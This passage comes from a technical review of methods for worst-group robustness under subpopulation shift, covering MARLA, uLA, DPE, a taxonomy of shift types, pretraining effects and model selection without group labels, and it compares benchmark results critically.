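
and takes the $k$ directions in which the weighted features vary most, written as the columns of a matrix $V_k$. The corrected outputs are

$$f_{\text{new}}(x)=f(x)+A^\top V_k^\top z(x).$$

Only $A$ changes during adaptation. It has $k$ rows and one column per class, and it starts at zero, so the initial predictions are those of the ERM network. With two classes and $k=10$, $A$ has 20 weights, whereas a last layer on 2,048 features has about 4,100. The training loss for $A$ uses the weights $\mu_i$ again.

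These steps can't distinguish a neglected group from examples that are hard for other reasons, such as wrong labels, as Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge. Their method also can't repair a network whose features lack the information needed to classify a group, and it requires the group's failures to appear in the adaptation set. It makes the same assumptions as JTT, but replaces JTT's error set with smooth weights and its second network with a small correction.

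Keeping the correction small seems to matter. When Gourabathina and colleagues let the whole last layer change, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.1% to 82.0% on Waterbirds and from 75.3% to 56.4% on CheXpert. In a synthetic task with $K$ minority groups that each needed a different direction, worst-group accuracy recovered only when $k$ reached $K$. Directions chosen from the unweighted features did not help for any $k$.

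### Results without any group labels

The next table compares MARLA with DPE, an ensemble method from another team, and with the best SubpopBench results. Each "best" figure comes from the algorithm that scored highest on that dataset's test set, which biases both "best" columns upward.

| Dataset | ERM | Best in SubpopBench, no labels | DPE, no labels | MARLA, no labels | Best in SubpopBench, labels | Share of the gap closed by MARLA |
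|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 89.0 | 91.0 | 90.1 | 91.0 | 96% |
| CelebA | 57.6 | 74.1 | 81.9 | 82.8 | 90.4 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 63.2 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 71.6 | 73.7 | 80% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 66.8 | 69.3 | 69.7 | 76.0 | 34% |
| CheXpert | 41.7 | 75.8 | not reported | 75.3 | 76.0 | 98% |

MARLA averages 77.9% on these five datasets without group labels, and SubpopBench's group DRO averages 77.7% with them. Group DRO's low score on Waterbirds lowers its average, so the similar averages don't show that MARLA has closed the gap. MARLA is still 7.6 points behind the best method with labels on CelebA and 6.3 points behind on MultiNLI. However, label-free results on CelebA have improved a lot since 2023, when the best of 17 algorithms reached 74%. Two separate methods now reach about 82%.

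MARLA and its baselines were probably tuned differently, which weakens the comparison. Gourabathina and colleagues mark the rows for ERM, CRT, JTT, CVaR DRO, DFR and LISA as reproduced or run in their own code. But on the five shared datasets, the worst-group accuracies and standard deviations in those rows match SubpopBench's to the decimal, so they are probably SubpopBench's own numbers. CivilComments shows that this can matter. The ERM baseline there has an average accuracy of 85.4% and a worst-group accuracy of 63.2%, while ERM in a later experiment in the same paper has 92.3% and 48.0%. MARLA's average accuracy is 91.4%, so the network it corrected was probably more like the second one.

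Not every recent method does well without labels. Gourabathina and colleagues also ran three newer methods for the same problem on the five datasets. Evidential Alignment averaged 66.6%, EVaLS 57.5% and SELF 44.8%, against 59.6% for ERM. SELF's standard deviation on CivilComments was 24 points. Gourabathina and colleagues had designed a competing method, and such unstable results may reflect poor settings as much as poor methods. Still, the results suggest that methods that look good with a labelled validation set can do worse than ERM when worst-class accuracy is used instead.

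MARLA depends less on validation labels. Choosing its settings by worst-group accuracy raised its score by 2.2 points on CelebA, 1.3 on CivilComments and 0.6 on Waterbirds, and lowered it by 0.1 on both MultiNLI and CheXpert.

### Labels for some groups only

Gourabathina and colleagues add a setting that SubpopBench lacks, in which the experimenter knows one attribute but the test covers others too. On CivilComments, for example, they gave each method the labels for one identity, such as Muslim, and measured the worst accuracy across all identities. They argue that this is closer to practice, because hospitals have often discovered a neglected group of patients only after using a treatment or a model.

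They also prove that any population with at least two groups contains some group whose omission from group DRO has one of two consequences. Either the ERM solution is also optimal for group DRO on the remaining groups, so group DRO need not improve on it, or some optimal group DRO solution does worse than ERM on the omitted group. The result doesn't apply to every omitted group, and it doesn't establish how often this happens or how large the harm is.

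In the experiments, partial labels still helped on CivilComments. ERM's worst-group accuracy was 48.0%. With labels for one identity, group DRO scored between 62.9% and 66.7%, depending on the identity. MARLA, which used those labels only to choose settings, scored between 65.2% and 66.8%. On CheXpert, group DRO with only race or only gender labelled scored about 70%, with standard deviations of over seven points. SubpopBench's group DRO over classes scored 74.7% on CheXpert with no attribute labels. These results come from different experiments, but they provide no evidence that partial group labels are better than class labels on CheXpert.

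## Which kinds of shift the methods handle

Class-balanced methods that used no group labels matched the best results obtained with group labels on CheXpert but barely beat ERM on MultiNLI. Yang and colleagues attribute such differences to the type of shift in each dataset. Their four types are based on a formula that shows why the type of shift matters.

### A prediction in three factors

Suppose an input $x$ consists of core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which belong to the class itself (the bird), and attributes $a$, which do not (the background). Bayes' rule then gives

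$$P(y\mid x)=\underbrace{\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{core features}}\cdot\underbrace{\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{attribute}}\cdot\underbrace{P(y)}_{\text{class}} .$$

The core-feature term measures how much more common the core features are in class $y$ than overall. Yang and colleagues assume that this term is the same in training and test data, so a shift can change only the attribute and class terms.

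The Waterbirds counts show how large these terms can be, if we assume that within a class the background doesn't depend on what the bird looks like. In training, 95% of landbirds and 5% of waterbirds are on land. For a bird on land, the attribute term therefore multiplies the odds of "landbird" by 19, and the class term multiplies them by another 3.3. A network that has learned these proportions will call such a bird a waterbird only if its core features are more than 62 times as common among waterbirds as among landbirds. In a test set with four equal groups, any ratio above 1 should be enough. Balancing the classes removes only the factor of 3.3, while balancing the groups removes both factors.

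Each type of shift corresponds to a change in one of the terms:

- In a spurious correlation, $P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})$ is much larger than $P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})$ in training and equal to it in the test data, so the attribute term raises the network's confidence in one class for no good reason.
- In attribute imbalance, some value $a$ is much more common than another value $a'$ within a class in training, and equally common in the test data.
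- In class imbalance, $P(y)$ is much larger for one class than for another in training, and equal in the test data.
- In attribute generalization, $P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})$ is zero in training for some value that does occur in the test data.

The derivation is weakest for attribute imbalance. Yang and colleagues write that the attribute term is larger for common values than for rare ones, but rarity cancels out when a value is equally rare in every class. If children make up 1% of the speakers for every word in a speech recognizer's training data, the term is 0.01/0.01 for children and 0.99/0.99 for adults, which is 1 for both. The ideal prediction stays the same, so the harm must come from having too few recordings of children to learn from, which correcting the network's bias toward some classes can't fix.

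For inputs with several attributes, Yang and colleagues assume that the attributes are independent, both overall and given the class and core features. The attribute term is then a product with one factor per attribute, and a factor equals 1 if its attribute is unrelated to the class. The assumption is doubtful for CivilComments, where a comment that mentions one religion is probably more likely to mention another. Their benchmark also uses only one attribute per dataset, and they cite earlier work in which reducing a network's reliance on one spurious attribute increased its reliance on another.

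### How much of each shift a dataset contains

To measure spurious correlation, Yang and colleagues use the normalized mutual information between attribute and class, and to measure imbalance they use normalized entropy:

$$\text{norm}\,I(A;Y)=\frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A)+H(Y)},\qquad \text{norm}\,H(Y)=\frac{H(Y)}{\log k}.$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, which is highest when all values are equally common, and $k$ is the number of classes. $I(A;Y)$ is how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the class. A normalized mutual information of 1 means the attribute and class determine each other, and a normalized entropy of 1 means there is no imbalance. The only check for attribute generalization is whether any group in the test set is missing from the training set.

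On Waterbirds the entropies are 0.78 bits for the class and 0.82 for the background, and the mutual information is 0.54 bits, which gives a normalized mutual information of 0.67. (The paper's table lists the mutual information as 0.37 because it uses natural logarithms there and base 2 for the entropies.) On CelebA the normalized value is only 0.11. About 94% of blond people in its training set are women, but the much larger group of people who aren't blond is 52% women, so gender is a weak predictor of whether someone is blond.

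Yet ERM did worse on CelebA than on Waterbirds. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the measure doesn't account for how easily a network can extract the attribute from the input. Bell and colleagues' $K$, which compares trained networks, puts the two datasets in the opposite order.

The next table shows these measurements alongside the gain over ERM from classifier retraining (CRT), which refits the last layer on class-balanced training data. It uses the runs without group labels. It omits MIMICNotes and CXRMultisite because their published scores in those runs don't seem to be worst-group accuracies.

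| Dataset | Shifts that Yang and colleagues mark | Mutual information, attribute and class | Attribute entropy | Class entropy | Gain from CRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | attribute and class imbalance | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.47 | +32.9 |
| CelebA | spurious correlation, class imbalance | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.61 | +12.0 |
| CivilComments | attribute and class imbalance | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.67 | +4.6 |
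| Waterbirds | spurious correlation, both imbalances | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.78 | +7.2 |
| MIMIC-CXR | attribute imbalance | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.97 | −0.5 |
| NICO++ | both imbalances, attribute generalization | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.98 | −1.7 |
| MetaShift | spurious correlation | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.99 | +1.0 |
| MultiNLI | attribute imbalance | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.99 | −1.0 |
| ImageNetBG | attribute generalization | no attribute labels | no attribute labels | 1.00 | +1.4 |
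| Living17 | attribute generalization | no attribute labels | no attribute labels | 1.00 | +3.4 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that existing methods consistently beat ERM on spurious correlation and class imbalance, improve little on attribute imbalance, and do no better or even worse on attribute generalization. But CRT's gains without group labels depend mainly on class imbalance. All four datasets with a class entropy below 0.8 gain more than four points, and none of the others do. MetaShift, the only dataset whose only shift is a spurious correlation, gains one point. The formula predicts this, since class labels can only correct the class term. Group labels also correct the attribute term, which would explain CRT's large gain from them on CelebA.

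### Balancing the features and the classifier separately

A network's features and its final classifier can respond differently to balancing. Yang and colleagues trained each part in three ways: on the data as it was, on balanced samples, and with examples weighted by the inverse of their group's size. They used classes where group labels were missing. They then averaged worst-group accuracy over the datasets in which each type of shift was dominant. These are the gains over ERM in percentage points:

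| | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Attribute generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing the classifier | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |
| Balancing the features | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

The classifier results fit the formula well. Spurious correlation and class imbalance distort how strongly the network prefers one class, and a new last layer can correct that without changing the features. Attribute imbalance does not cause this distortion, and balancing the classifier did not help there.

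Balancing the features did help with attribute imbalance, perhaps because the network saw the rare attribute values more often. Yang and colleagues call the gain notable and conclude, disagreeing with Izmailov and colleagues, that ERM features are good enough only for certain shifts. But the gain is small, at 1.1 points averaged over a few datasets, when ERM's standard deviation on MultiNLI alone is 2.3 points. The evidence that balancing the features solves attribute imbalance is therefore weaker than the evidence that balancing the classifier fails to solve it.

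### Groups with no training examples

Reweighting estimates the loss on a test set from training examples. If a group makes up a fraction $\alpha_g$ of the $n$ training examples and $\beta_g$ of the test examples, then

$$\sum_g \beta_g L_g=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\beta_{g(i)}}{\alpha_{g(i)}}\;\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i),$$

where $g(i)$ is the group of example $i$. A group with 56 examples gets a large weight and a noisy estimate. A group with no examples has $\alpha_g=0$, so its weight is undefined, and there is no loss to multiply by it. Other methods have the same problem. Group DRO takes the maximum over groups whose loss it can compute, and JTT can't add a missing group's mistakes to its error set. Group labels don't help either, because there is nothing to label.

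Among the three datasets with attribute generalization, NICO++ includes all six contexts in training, though not with every class, while the test backgrounds in ImageNetBG and the test subclasses in Living17 are entirely new. ImageNetBG and Living17 have no attribute labels. Of the 17 algorithms, CRT scored highest on ImageNetBG without attribute labels, at 78.2%, against 76.8% for ERM.

NICO++ does have labels. Yang and colleagues report these results for methods that could use them, with models chosen on the test set:

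| Method, with group labels | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.5 | 37.6 ± 2.0 |
| Group DRO | 83.2 | 37.8 ± 1.8 |
| DFR | 75.6 | 23.7 ± 0.7 |
| CRT | 85.2 | 43.3 ± 2.7 |
| ReWeightCRT | 85.0 | 23.3 ± 1.4 |

Group DRO is level with ERM, and DFR (last-layer retraining on balanced validation data) is 14 points below both. Yang and colleagues removed every combination of class and context with fewer than 75 images from the training set but kept those images for validation and testing. DFR's new last layer therefore trained on some of these combinations but still did worse, probably because it had to learn 60 classes from at most 8,726 images instead of 62,657.

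### The coarse scale of NICO++

CRT and ReWeightCRT differ only in whether they resample or reweight the examples. Their average accuracies are within 0.2 points of each other, but their worst-group accuracies are 20 points apart, probably because the test groups are small. The test set was meant to have 50 images in each of the 360 possible groups. With 50 images, one image changes a group's accuracy by two points, and an accuracy near 40% has a standard error of about seven points.

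Taking the minimum over so many groups also makes the score lower than the true worst-group accuracy. A classifier with a true accuracy of 84% in all 360 groups would typically have a measured accuracy of about 68% on its worst group.

Some groups must be much smaller than 50. If 25 of a combination's 30 images went to the validation set, only five were left for testing. Two correct answers out of five would explain why several methods score exactly 40.0% with labels. Even if the classifier's true accuracy on groups of that size were 84%, about one in thirty of them would score 40% or lower by chance. A gain of a few points on NICO++, or the lack of one, is therefore weak evidence about attribute generalization. Accuracy pooled over all the missing combinations would be a much better measure.

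### Shapes in colours that never occurred in training

Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) built a cleaner test in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*. They argue that supposedly label-free methods still depend on group information because they assume that every group occurs in training and usually need group labels for model selection.

Their test uses MPI3D, a set of photographs of a robotic arm holding a coloured object. The task is to name the object's shape, and its colour is the spurious attribute. There are six shapes and six colours, so 36 combinations. For each shape, the training set has only $C$ of the six colours, with $C$ between 2 and 5. All shapes are equally common in the training set, and so are all colours. The test set has all 36 combinations in equal proportions. The validation set has only the combinations from the training set, so colour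 labels offer no advantage in model selection. Each result is an average over five random choices of combinations.

The table shows average accuracy over the 36 combinations, not worst-group accuracy. LC is an earlier method that trains a biased network alongside the main one and adjusts for the biased network's predictions. uLA is the method Tsirigotis and colleagues propose.

| Method | 2 colours per shape | 3 colours | 4 colours | 5 colours |
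|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test images with a combination from training | 33.3 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| ERM | 31.9 ± 1.7 | 47.7 ± 4.1 | 71.9 ± 7.7 | 83.1 ± 8.6 |
| Group DRO, with colour labels | 31.2 ± 1.9 | 46.0 ± 4.1 | 69.7 ± 7.8 | 82.2 ± 8.4 |
| JTT | 31.9 ± 0.9 | 48.9 ± 2.0 | 67.8 ± 3.1 | 83.3 ± 3.5 |
| LC | 31.3 ± 1.0 | 45.0 ± 2.3 | 61.7 ± 5.1 | 94.6 ± 0.9 |
| uLA | 59.6 ± 3.1 | 80.5 ± 3.2 | 91.1 ± 3.5 | 98.1 ± 0.6 |

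ERM's accuracy is close to the share of familiar combinations, which suggests that it gets nearly all of those right and nearly all the new ones wrong. A classifier can do this by using colour to rule out shapes. If no blue cube occurred in training, it never answers "cube" for a blue object, so it does worse than guessing on blue cubes. Group DRO does no better despite its colour labels, as expected from the argument about missing groups. Tsirigotis and colleagues write that none of the older methods exceeds the share of familiar combinations. This holds except for LC with five colours per shape, where LC gained 11.5 points over ERM.

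If uLA got every familiar combination right, its accuracy on new ones was about 39%, 61%, 73% and 88% for $C$ = 2, 3, 4 and 5. These are minimums, because any mistakes on familiar combinations would mean more correct answers on new ones.

### Why pretrained features helped

uLA builds on logit adjustment, a technique that changes the network's raw class scores (logits) during training. With a known attribute $z$, the network $h_\theta$ trains on the probabilities

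$$p_\theta(y\mid x,z)\propto\exp\big(h_\theta(x)_y+\log\hat p(y\mid z)\big),$$

where $\hat p(y\mid z)$ is the frequency of class $y$ among training examples with attribute $z$. After training, the network predicts from $h_\theta$ alone. In the terms of the earlier formula, if the attribute depends on the core features only through the class, the attribute and class terms multiply to $P(y\mid a)$ divided by a factor that is the same for every class. Adding $\log\hat p(y\mid z)$ as a fixed offset lets the network learn just the core-feature term.

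The technique can still work when a combination is missing from the training data. If there are no blue cubes, for example, the offset for "cube" on a blue object is $\log 0=-\infty$. The network then gets no penalty for a high cube score on a blue sphere, so it has no reason to learn that blue objects are never cubes. Tsirigotis and colleagues prove that minimizing this loss maximizes a lower bound on group-balanced accuracy, assuming the network can represent the true distribution and the evidence from the core features doesn't depend on the attribute.

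uLA does this without attribute labels, in four steps:

1. It trains a network on the unlabelled training images by self-supervised learning, a method that teaches a network to recognize altered copies of the same picture.
2. It freezes this network and fits a linear classifier for the class on its features. This classifier tends to rely on the easy attribute, so its predictions can replace the attribute labels.
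3. It counts how often each true class occurs with each prediction, which gives an estimate of $\hat p(y\mid z)$.
4. It continues to train the pretrained network on the class labels with the offsets from step 3.

uLA also uses its biased classifier to choose settings. It sorts the validation images into cells by true class and biased prediction, then selects the model with the highest average accuracy over these cells, or the highest accuracy on the worst cell.

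On CelebA, uLA reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.5 ± 3.7% without group labels at any stage. This is higher than the roughly 82% of MARLA and DPE, though it varied a lot between runs. uLA reached 86.1 ± 1.5% on Waterbirds, where the balanced validation set again helps. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which 99% of the training images followed a spurious correlation between texture and class, uLA's average accuracy over the groups was 62.5%, compared with 38.3% for group DRO and 25.8% for ERM.

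The gains came from different parts of the method on different datasets. On CelebA and the CIFAR-10 task, ordinary training from the pretrained network was not much better than training from scratch, and most of the gain came from the offsets. On MPI3D, Tsirigotis and colleagues credit the self-supervised pretraining. With three colours per shape, a plain linear classifier on the pretrained features scored 66.1% on the test set, 18 points above ERM. Self-supervised training doesn't use the shape labels, so colour can't become a shortcut for shape while the network learns its features. The pretraining also used only the training images, so the network had not seen the missing combinations.

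The offsets in uLA helped little on MPI3D, probably because its biased classifier predicts a shape, and each colour appears with several shapes. Logit adjustment with true colour labels scored much higher. So group labels can help with missing combinations if a method uses them to account for the correlation instead of reweighting examples. This still requires every colour to occur in training with some shape. The method could not compute frequencies for the new backgrounds in ImageNetBG.

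The evidence comes from one synthetic task with small images and a single known attribute. Tsirigotis and colleagues call for tests on real data, where the missing combinations would be unknown.

### Diverse Prototypical Ensembles

*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) claims progress on attribute imbalance and attribute generalization, the two types of shift where SubpopBench found little or no progress. It reports that DPE consistently achieves the highest worst-group accuracy under both.

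DPE freezes the features $f(x)$ of an ERM network and replaces its last layer with 15 sets of prototypes. A prototype is a point $p^{(y)}$ in feature space that represents a class, and the probability of the class falls with the distance $D$ to it:

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{-D(f(x),\,p^{(y)})}}{\sum_{k}e^{-D(f(x),\,p^{(k)})}} .$$

DPE trains its prototype sets one after another, each on a different class-balanced sample of the validation data. An extra loss penalizes a new prototype for pointing in the same direction as earlier prototypes of its class. The final prediction averages the probabilities from all 15 sets. The idea is that if one set relies on the background, another will rely on something else.

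To and colleagues also trained their ERM networks for longer than SubpopBench did and with stronger image augmentation (random cropping and flipping). A fair test of DPE therefore compares it with these networks:

| Dataset | ERM in SubpopBench | Longer-trained ERM | The same network with DPE | Gain from DPE | DPE with group labels in validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 77.9 | 94.1 | +16.2 | 94.1 |
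| CelebA | 57.6 | 66.5 | 84.6 | +18.1 | 90.3 |
| MetaShift | 82.1 | 80.0 | 83.6 | +3.6 | 91.7 |
| CivilComments | 63.2 | 69.4 | 68.9 | −0.5 | 70.8 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 66.5 | 70.9 | +4.4 | 75.3 |
| CheXpert | 41.7 | 75.6 | 76.8 | +1.2 | 76.0 |
| ImageNetBG | 76.8 | 86.4 | 88.1 | +1.7 | no labels exist |
| NICO++ | 35.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 | +16.7 | not reported |
| Living17 | 27.7 | 53.3 | 63.0 | +9.7 | no labels exist |

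For attribute imbalance, To and colleagues cite CheXpert and CivilComments. But CheXpert mainly has class imbalance by SubpopBench's measure, and 34 of the 35 points gained there come from the longer-trained network. That is a surprisingly large gain for longer training and augmentation alone. On CivilComments, DPE lowered the score slightly. The 4.4-point gain on MultiNLI is better evidence, because that dataset has by far the most uneven attribute and almost equal classes. But DPE isn't the best method there. To and colleagues list 73.4% for AFR, which also refits the last layer. They took that figure from the AFR paper, so AFR may have had group labels for tuning.

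Their evidence on attribute generalization is also mixed. DPE trains on validation data, which on NICO++ includes the class-attribute combinations missing from the training set. It scores exactly 50.0% there with every seed, which could mean one correct answer out of two. An ensemble of linear classifiers trained on similar samples scored zero on the same dataset. On ImageNetBG, most of DPE's gain over the SubpopBench results comes from training the network longer, and DPE itself adds 1.7 points.

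Living17 provides the strongest support for DPE. Its validation set is a tenth of the images that are not in the test set, so it probably contains only the subclasses used in training. The 9.7-point gain is then on animals that DPE's prototypes never trained on. The features, however, may have been trained on these animals. Yang and colleagues trained their Living17 networks from scratch, while To and colleagues say they used pretrained networks for all image data. Living17's images come from ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet in the usual way would already have been trained on the "unseen" subclasses with their labels. This probably explains why plain ERM scored 48.0% in To and colleagues' experiments and 27.7% in SubpopBench. The 57.7% average that To and colleagues quote for ERM over nine datasets mixes the two sets of results, since it can be reproduced only by using 27.7%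 for Living17.

The prototypes' diversity accounts for only a small part of the gains. Going from one prototype per class to 15 raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift and CheXpert by an average of 3.7% in relative terms, or about three points, and using more than 15 gave no further gain. Most of the improvement on Waterbirds and CelebA must therefore come from refitting the classifier on balanced data, as in DFR. To et al. say they have no theoretical explanation for the effect of diversity.

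In the last column of the table, group labels add 5.7 points to DPE's score on CelebA and 8.1 on MetaShift, both of which have a spurious correlation. They add nothing on CheXpert, where class labels are enough. They add nothing on Waterbirds either, because its validation set is already balanced within each class.

### Larger pretraining sets

If a training set lacks a group, examples from elsewhere might supply it. Yang and colleagues conclude that the pretraining dataset affects worst-group accuracy more than anything else they varied about the initial network, and that larger and more diverse sets are better. Their comparison with ERM, JTT and DFR on CheXpert, NICO++ and Waterbirds, without group labels, partly supports this:

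| Network | Pretraining | Images | ERM on NICO++ | Average over three methods and three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1K, with labels | 1.2 million | 33.3 | 49.8 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21K, with labels | 14 million | 50.0 | 62.1 |
| ViT-B | SWAG, with hashtags | 3.6 billion | 50.0 | 65.6 |
| ViT-B | CLIP on OpenAI's data, with captions | 400 million | 33.3 | 48.0 |
| ViT-B | CLIP on LAION-2B, with captions | 2.3 billion | 30.0 | 49.8 |
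| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K, with labels | 1.2 million | 40.0 | 58.9 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-21K, with labels | 14 million | 40.0 | 60.4 |

Larger labelled pretraining sets helped ViT-B, as in the earlier ERM results, but size alone doesn't explain the differences. CLIP, which learns to match pictures with their captions, was pretrained on over two billion images and did no better on average than a network pretrained on 1.2 million labelled ones. For the ResNet-50, moving to the larger ImageNet set made no difference on NICO++, raised ERM's score by 7.5 points on Waterbirds and lowered it by 13.9 points on CheXpert.

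Other studies also found that the benefit depends on the network. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (2022), pretraining on ImageNet-21K instead of ImageNet-1K raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA by 6% for a vision transformer and by 1.5% for a large convolutional network (BiT). Izmailov and colleagues reached 88.9% on Waterbirds with ConvNeXt Large, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-22K, almost matching the 89.3% they cite for a vision transformer. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021), pretrained networks did much better on the worst group than networks trained from scratch, and larger pretrained networks did better than smaller ones on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. Group DRO was still generally better than ERM in those experiments.

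On CivilComments, RoBERTa had lower worst-group accuracy with ERM than BERT (61.0% vs. 65.6%), even though it has the same architecture and was pretrained on much more text.

On NICO++, the rise from 33.3% to 50.0% could come from a few test images in one small group. The dataset's contexts are ordinary places such as grass, rock and water, and billions of Instagram photographs probably include many of the combinations missing from its training set. In that case, pretraining supplied the missing groups, and the network did not learn to handle attribute values it had never seen. MPI3D is a better test of that ability because its pretraining used no outside images.

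## Choosing a model without group labels

A method that trains without group labels still depends on them if researchers choose its settings and stopping point by worst-group validation accuracy. JTT, for example, is identical to ERM when its upweighting factor $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ is 1, so choosing this factor by worst-group validation accuracy also determines how far the final network moves away from one trained with ERM.

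### What average accuracy rewards

The obvious score without group labels is average validation accuracy, which weights each group by its size. Blond men make up 0.9% of CelebA. If a network's accuracy on them rose from 47.2% to 100%, its average accuracy would rise by less than half a point, and a loss of half a point on everyone else would cancel the gain. Liu and colleagues report 95.6% average accuracy and 47.2% worst-group accuracy for ERM on this dataset, against 92.9% and 88.9% for group DRO. Anyone choosing between the two networks by average accuracy would pick ERM and lose almost 42 points on blond men.

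The same thing happens when choosing settings for a single method. Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy typically led to a smaller penalty on large parameters and more epochs of training. Both help a network fit every training example, and reweighting then loses its effect. When CVaR DRO was tuned this way, its worst-group accuracy dropped from 75.9% to 62.0% on Waterbirds and from 64.4% to 36.1% on CelebA. The worst-group accuracy of JTT and LfF fell by similar or larger amounts.

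Idrissi and colleagues measured the loss for all seven of their methods. These are worst-group accuracies averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments:

| Method | Group labels in training | Chosen by worst-group validation accuracy | Chosen by average validation accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBG | yes | 78.8 | 68.4 | 10.4 |
| RWY | no | 76.2 | 63.1 | 13.1 |
| Group DRO | yes | 80.5 | 65.6 | 14.9 |
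| ERM | no | 73.5 | 57.9 | 15.6 |
| RWG | yes | 78.4 | 61.2 | 17.2 |
| JTT | no | 74.1 | 54.4 | 19.7 |
| SUBY | no | 69.6 | 45.2 | 24.4 |

Group DRO, which uses group labels in training, scores 7 or 8 points higher than ERM, with or without group labels in the validation set. Validation labels improve both methods by about twice as much. ERM with validation labels beats group DRO without them, 73.5% to 65.6%. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter most for model selection and much less for training. JTT, designed for training without group labels, scores 3.5 points below ERM when the validation labels are missing too.

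Group-balanced subsampling (SUBG) loses the least, perhaps partly because stopping at the wrong point hurts it less than it hurts RWY, RWG and group DRO, which peak early and then decline. Since SUBG barely depends on early stopping, most of its 10.4-point loss must come from other settings, perhaps the learning rate, which mattered most in the search.

### Worst-class accuracy as the criterion

Yang and colleagues asked in 2023 whether a better score than average accuracy could do the job without group labels. They took models from many methods on all 12 of their datasets and looked back over the validation scores from each training run. For each of 14 criteria, they stopped the run where the criterion was best and compared the resulting worst-group test accuracy with that of the best possible stopping point, which they found using the test set. Two of the criteria were worst-class accuracy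 and overall accuracy, with these losses in percentage points:

| Dataset | Loss with worst-class accuracy | Loss with overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CXRMultisite | 6.9 ± 10.7 | 8.2 ± 11.4 |
| NICO++ | 5.3 ± 5.6 | 7.1 ± 5.8 |
| CelebA | 5.0 ± 6.3 | 18.6 ± 12.0 |
| CivilComments | 3.2 ± 5.2 | 13.7 ± 9.5 |
| MultiNLI | 1.9 ± 2.9 | 3.7 ± 3.9 |
| Living17 | 1.6 ± 2.3 | 4.5 ± 5.4 |
| MetaShift | 1.5 ± 3.0 | 1.9 ± 3.3 |
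| MIMIC-CXR | 0.9 ± 1.0 | 5.1 ± 6.3 |
| Waterbirds | 0.8 ± 1.4 | 7.2 ± 11.7 |
| ImageNetBG | 0.7 ± 1.3 | 0.9 ± 1.6 |
| CheXpert | 0.4 ± 0.8 | 30.9 ± 24.9 |
| MIMICNotes | 0.1 ± 0.5 | 19.9 ± 26.0 |
| Average | 2.4 | 10.2 |

Worst-class accuracy was the best of the 14 criteria, or tied for best, on 10 of the 12 datasets. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the class accuracies, lost 3.4 points on average, and calibration error, which compares a network's confidence with its accuracy, lost 17.9. On CXRMultisite every criterion lost between 6 and 10 points, so no criterion computed from class labels and predictions found the right stopping point there.

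The standard deviations are mostly larger than the averages. Losses can't be negative, since no stopping point can beat the best one, so a spread this wide means that many models lose almost nothing while a few lose a lot. For example, if each model on CivilComments lost either nothing or some fixed amount, an average of 3.2 with a standard deviation of 5.2 would mean that about 27% of the models lost 12 points each. Someone who trains a single model should expect a small loss with some risk of a large one.

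These results don't contradict those of Idrissi and colleagues, who tested average accuracy as a selection criterion but not worst-class accuracy. Both studies found a large loss from selecting by average accuracy. On the four datasets they share, the loss was 10.8 points in Yang and colleagues' test and 16.5 points, averaged over the seven methods, in Idrissi and colleagues' study. Part of the difference probably arises because Yang and colleagues used the criterion only to pick a stopping point within a run. Idrissi and colleagues also used it to pick among 50 combinations of settings, including weight decay, which created more opportunities for a bad choice.

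Testing only stopping points might therefore make worst-class accuracy look like a safer criterion than it is. But when Yang and colleagues also used worst-class accuracy to choose the settings, the average loss compared with a labelled validation set was still under two points.

### When the worst class reveals the worst group

The accuracy of class $y$ is a weighted average over its groups:

$$A_y=\sum_a \pi_{a\mid y}\,A_{y,a},$$

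where $\pi_{a\mid y}$ is the proportion of class $y$ that has attribute $a$ in the validation set. The worst class can't score lower than the worst group, and the two are close when the groups within a class succeed and fail together. This is typical of class imbalance. On CheXpert, a network that nearly always predicts the common class is wrong on most of the rare one, whatever the patient's race or gender. Its overall accuracy can still be about 90%, which explains why stopping by overall accuracy lost 31 points there and stopping by worst-class accuracy lost 0.4.

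CelebA is a less clear case. Liu and colleagues report that ERM is right on 89.1% of blond women and 47.2% of blond men. Men are 5.7% of the blond people in the training set, and with the same proportion in validation, ERM's accuracy on the blond class would be 86.7%. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 88.9%, so its accuracy on each class must be at least that high. Choosing by worst-class accuracy would therefore correctly pick group DRO, while choosing by average accuracy would pick ERM. However, ERM's low accuracy on the blond class comes mostly from blond women, on whom it does poorly because blond people are a rare class.

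Now suppose the classes are equally common and only the attribute is a problem. In the following made-up example, a "shortcut" network relies on the attribute and a "robust" network mostly doesn't. Each network behaves the same way on both classes.

| | Shortcut network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the attribute fits the class | 99% | 94% |
| Accuracy where it doesn't (the worst group) | 30% | 88% |
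| Worst-class accuracy if 5% of each class doesn't fit | 95.6% | 93.7% |
| Worst-class accuracy if 10% doesn't fit | 92.1% | 93.4% |
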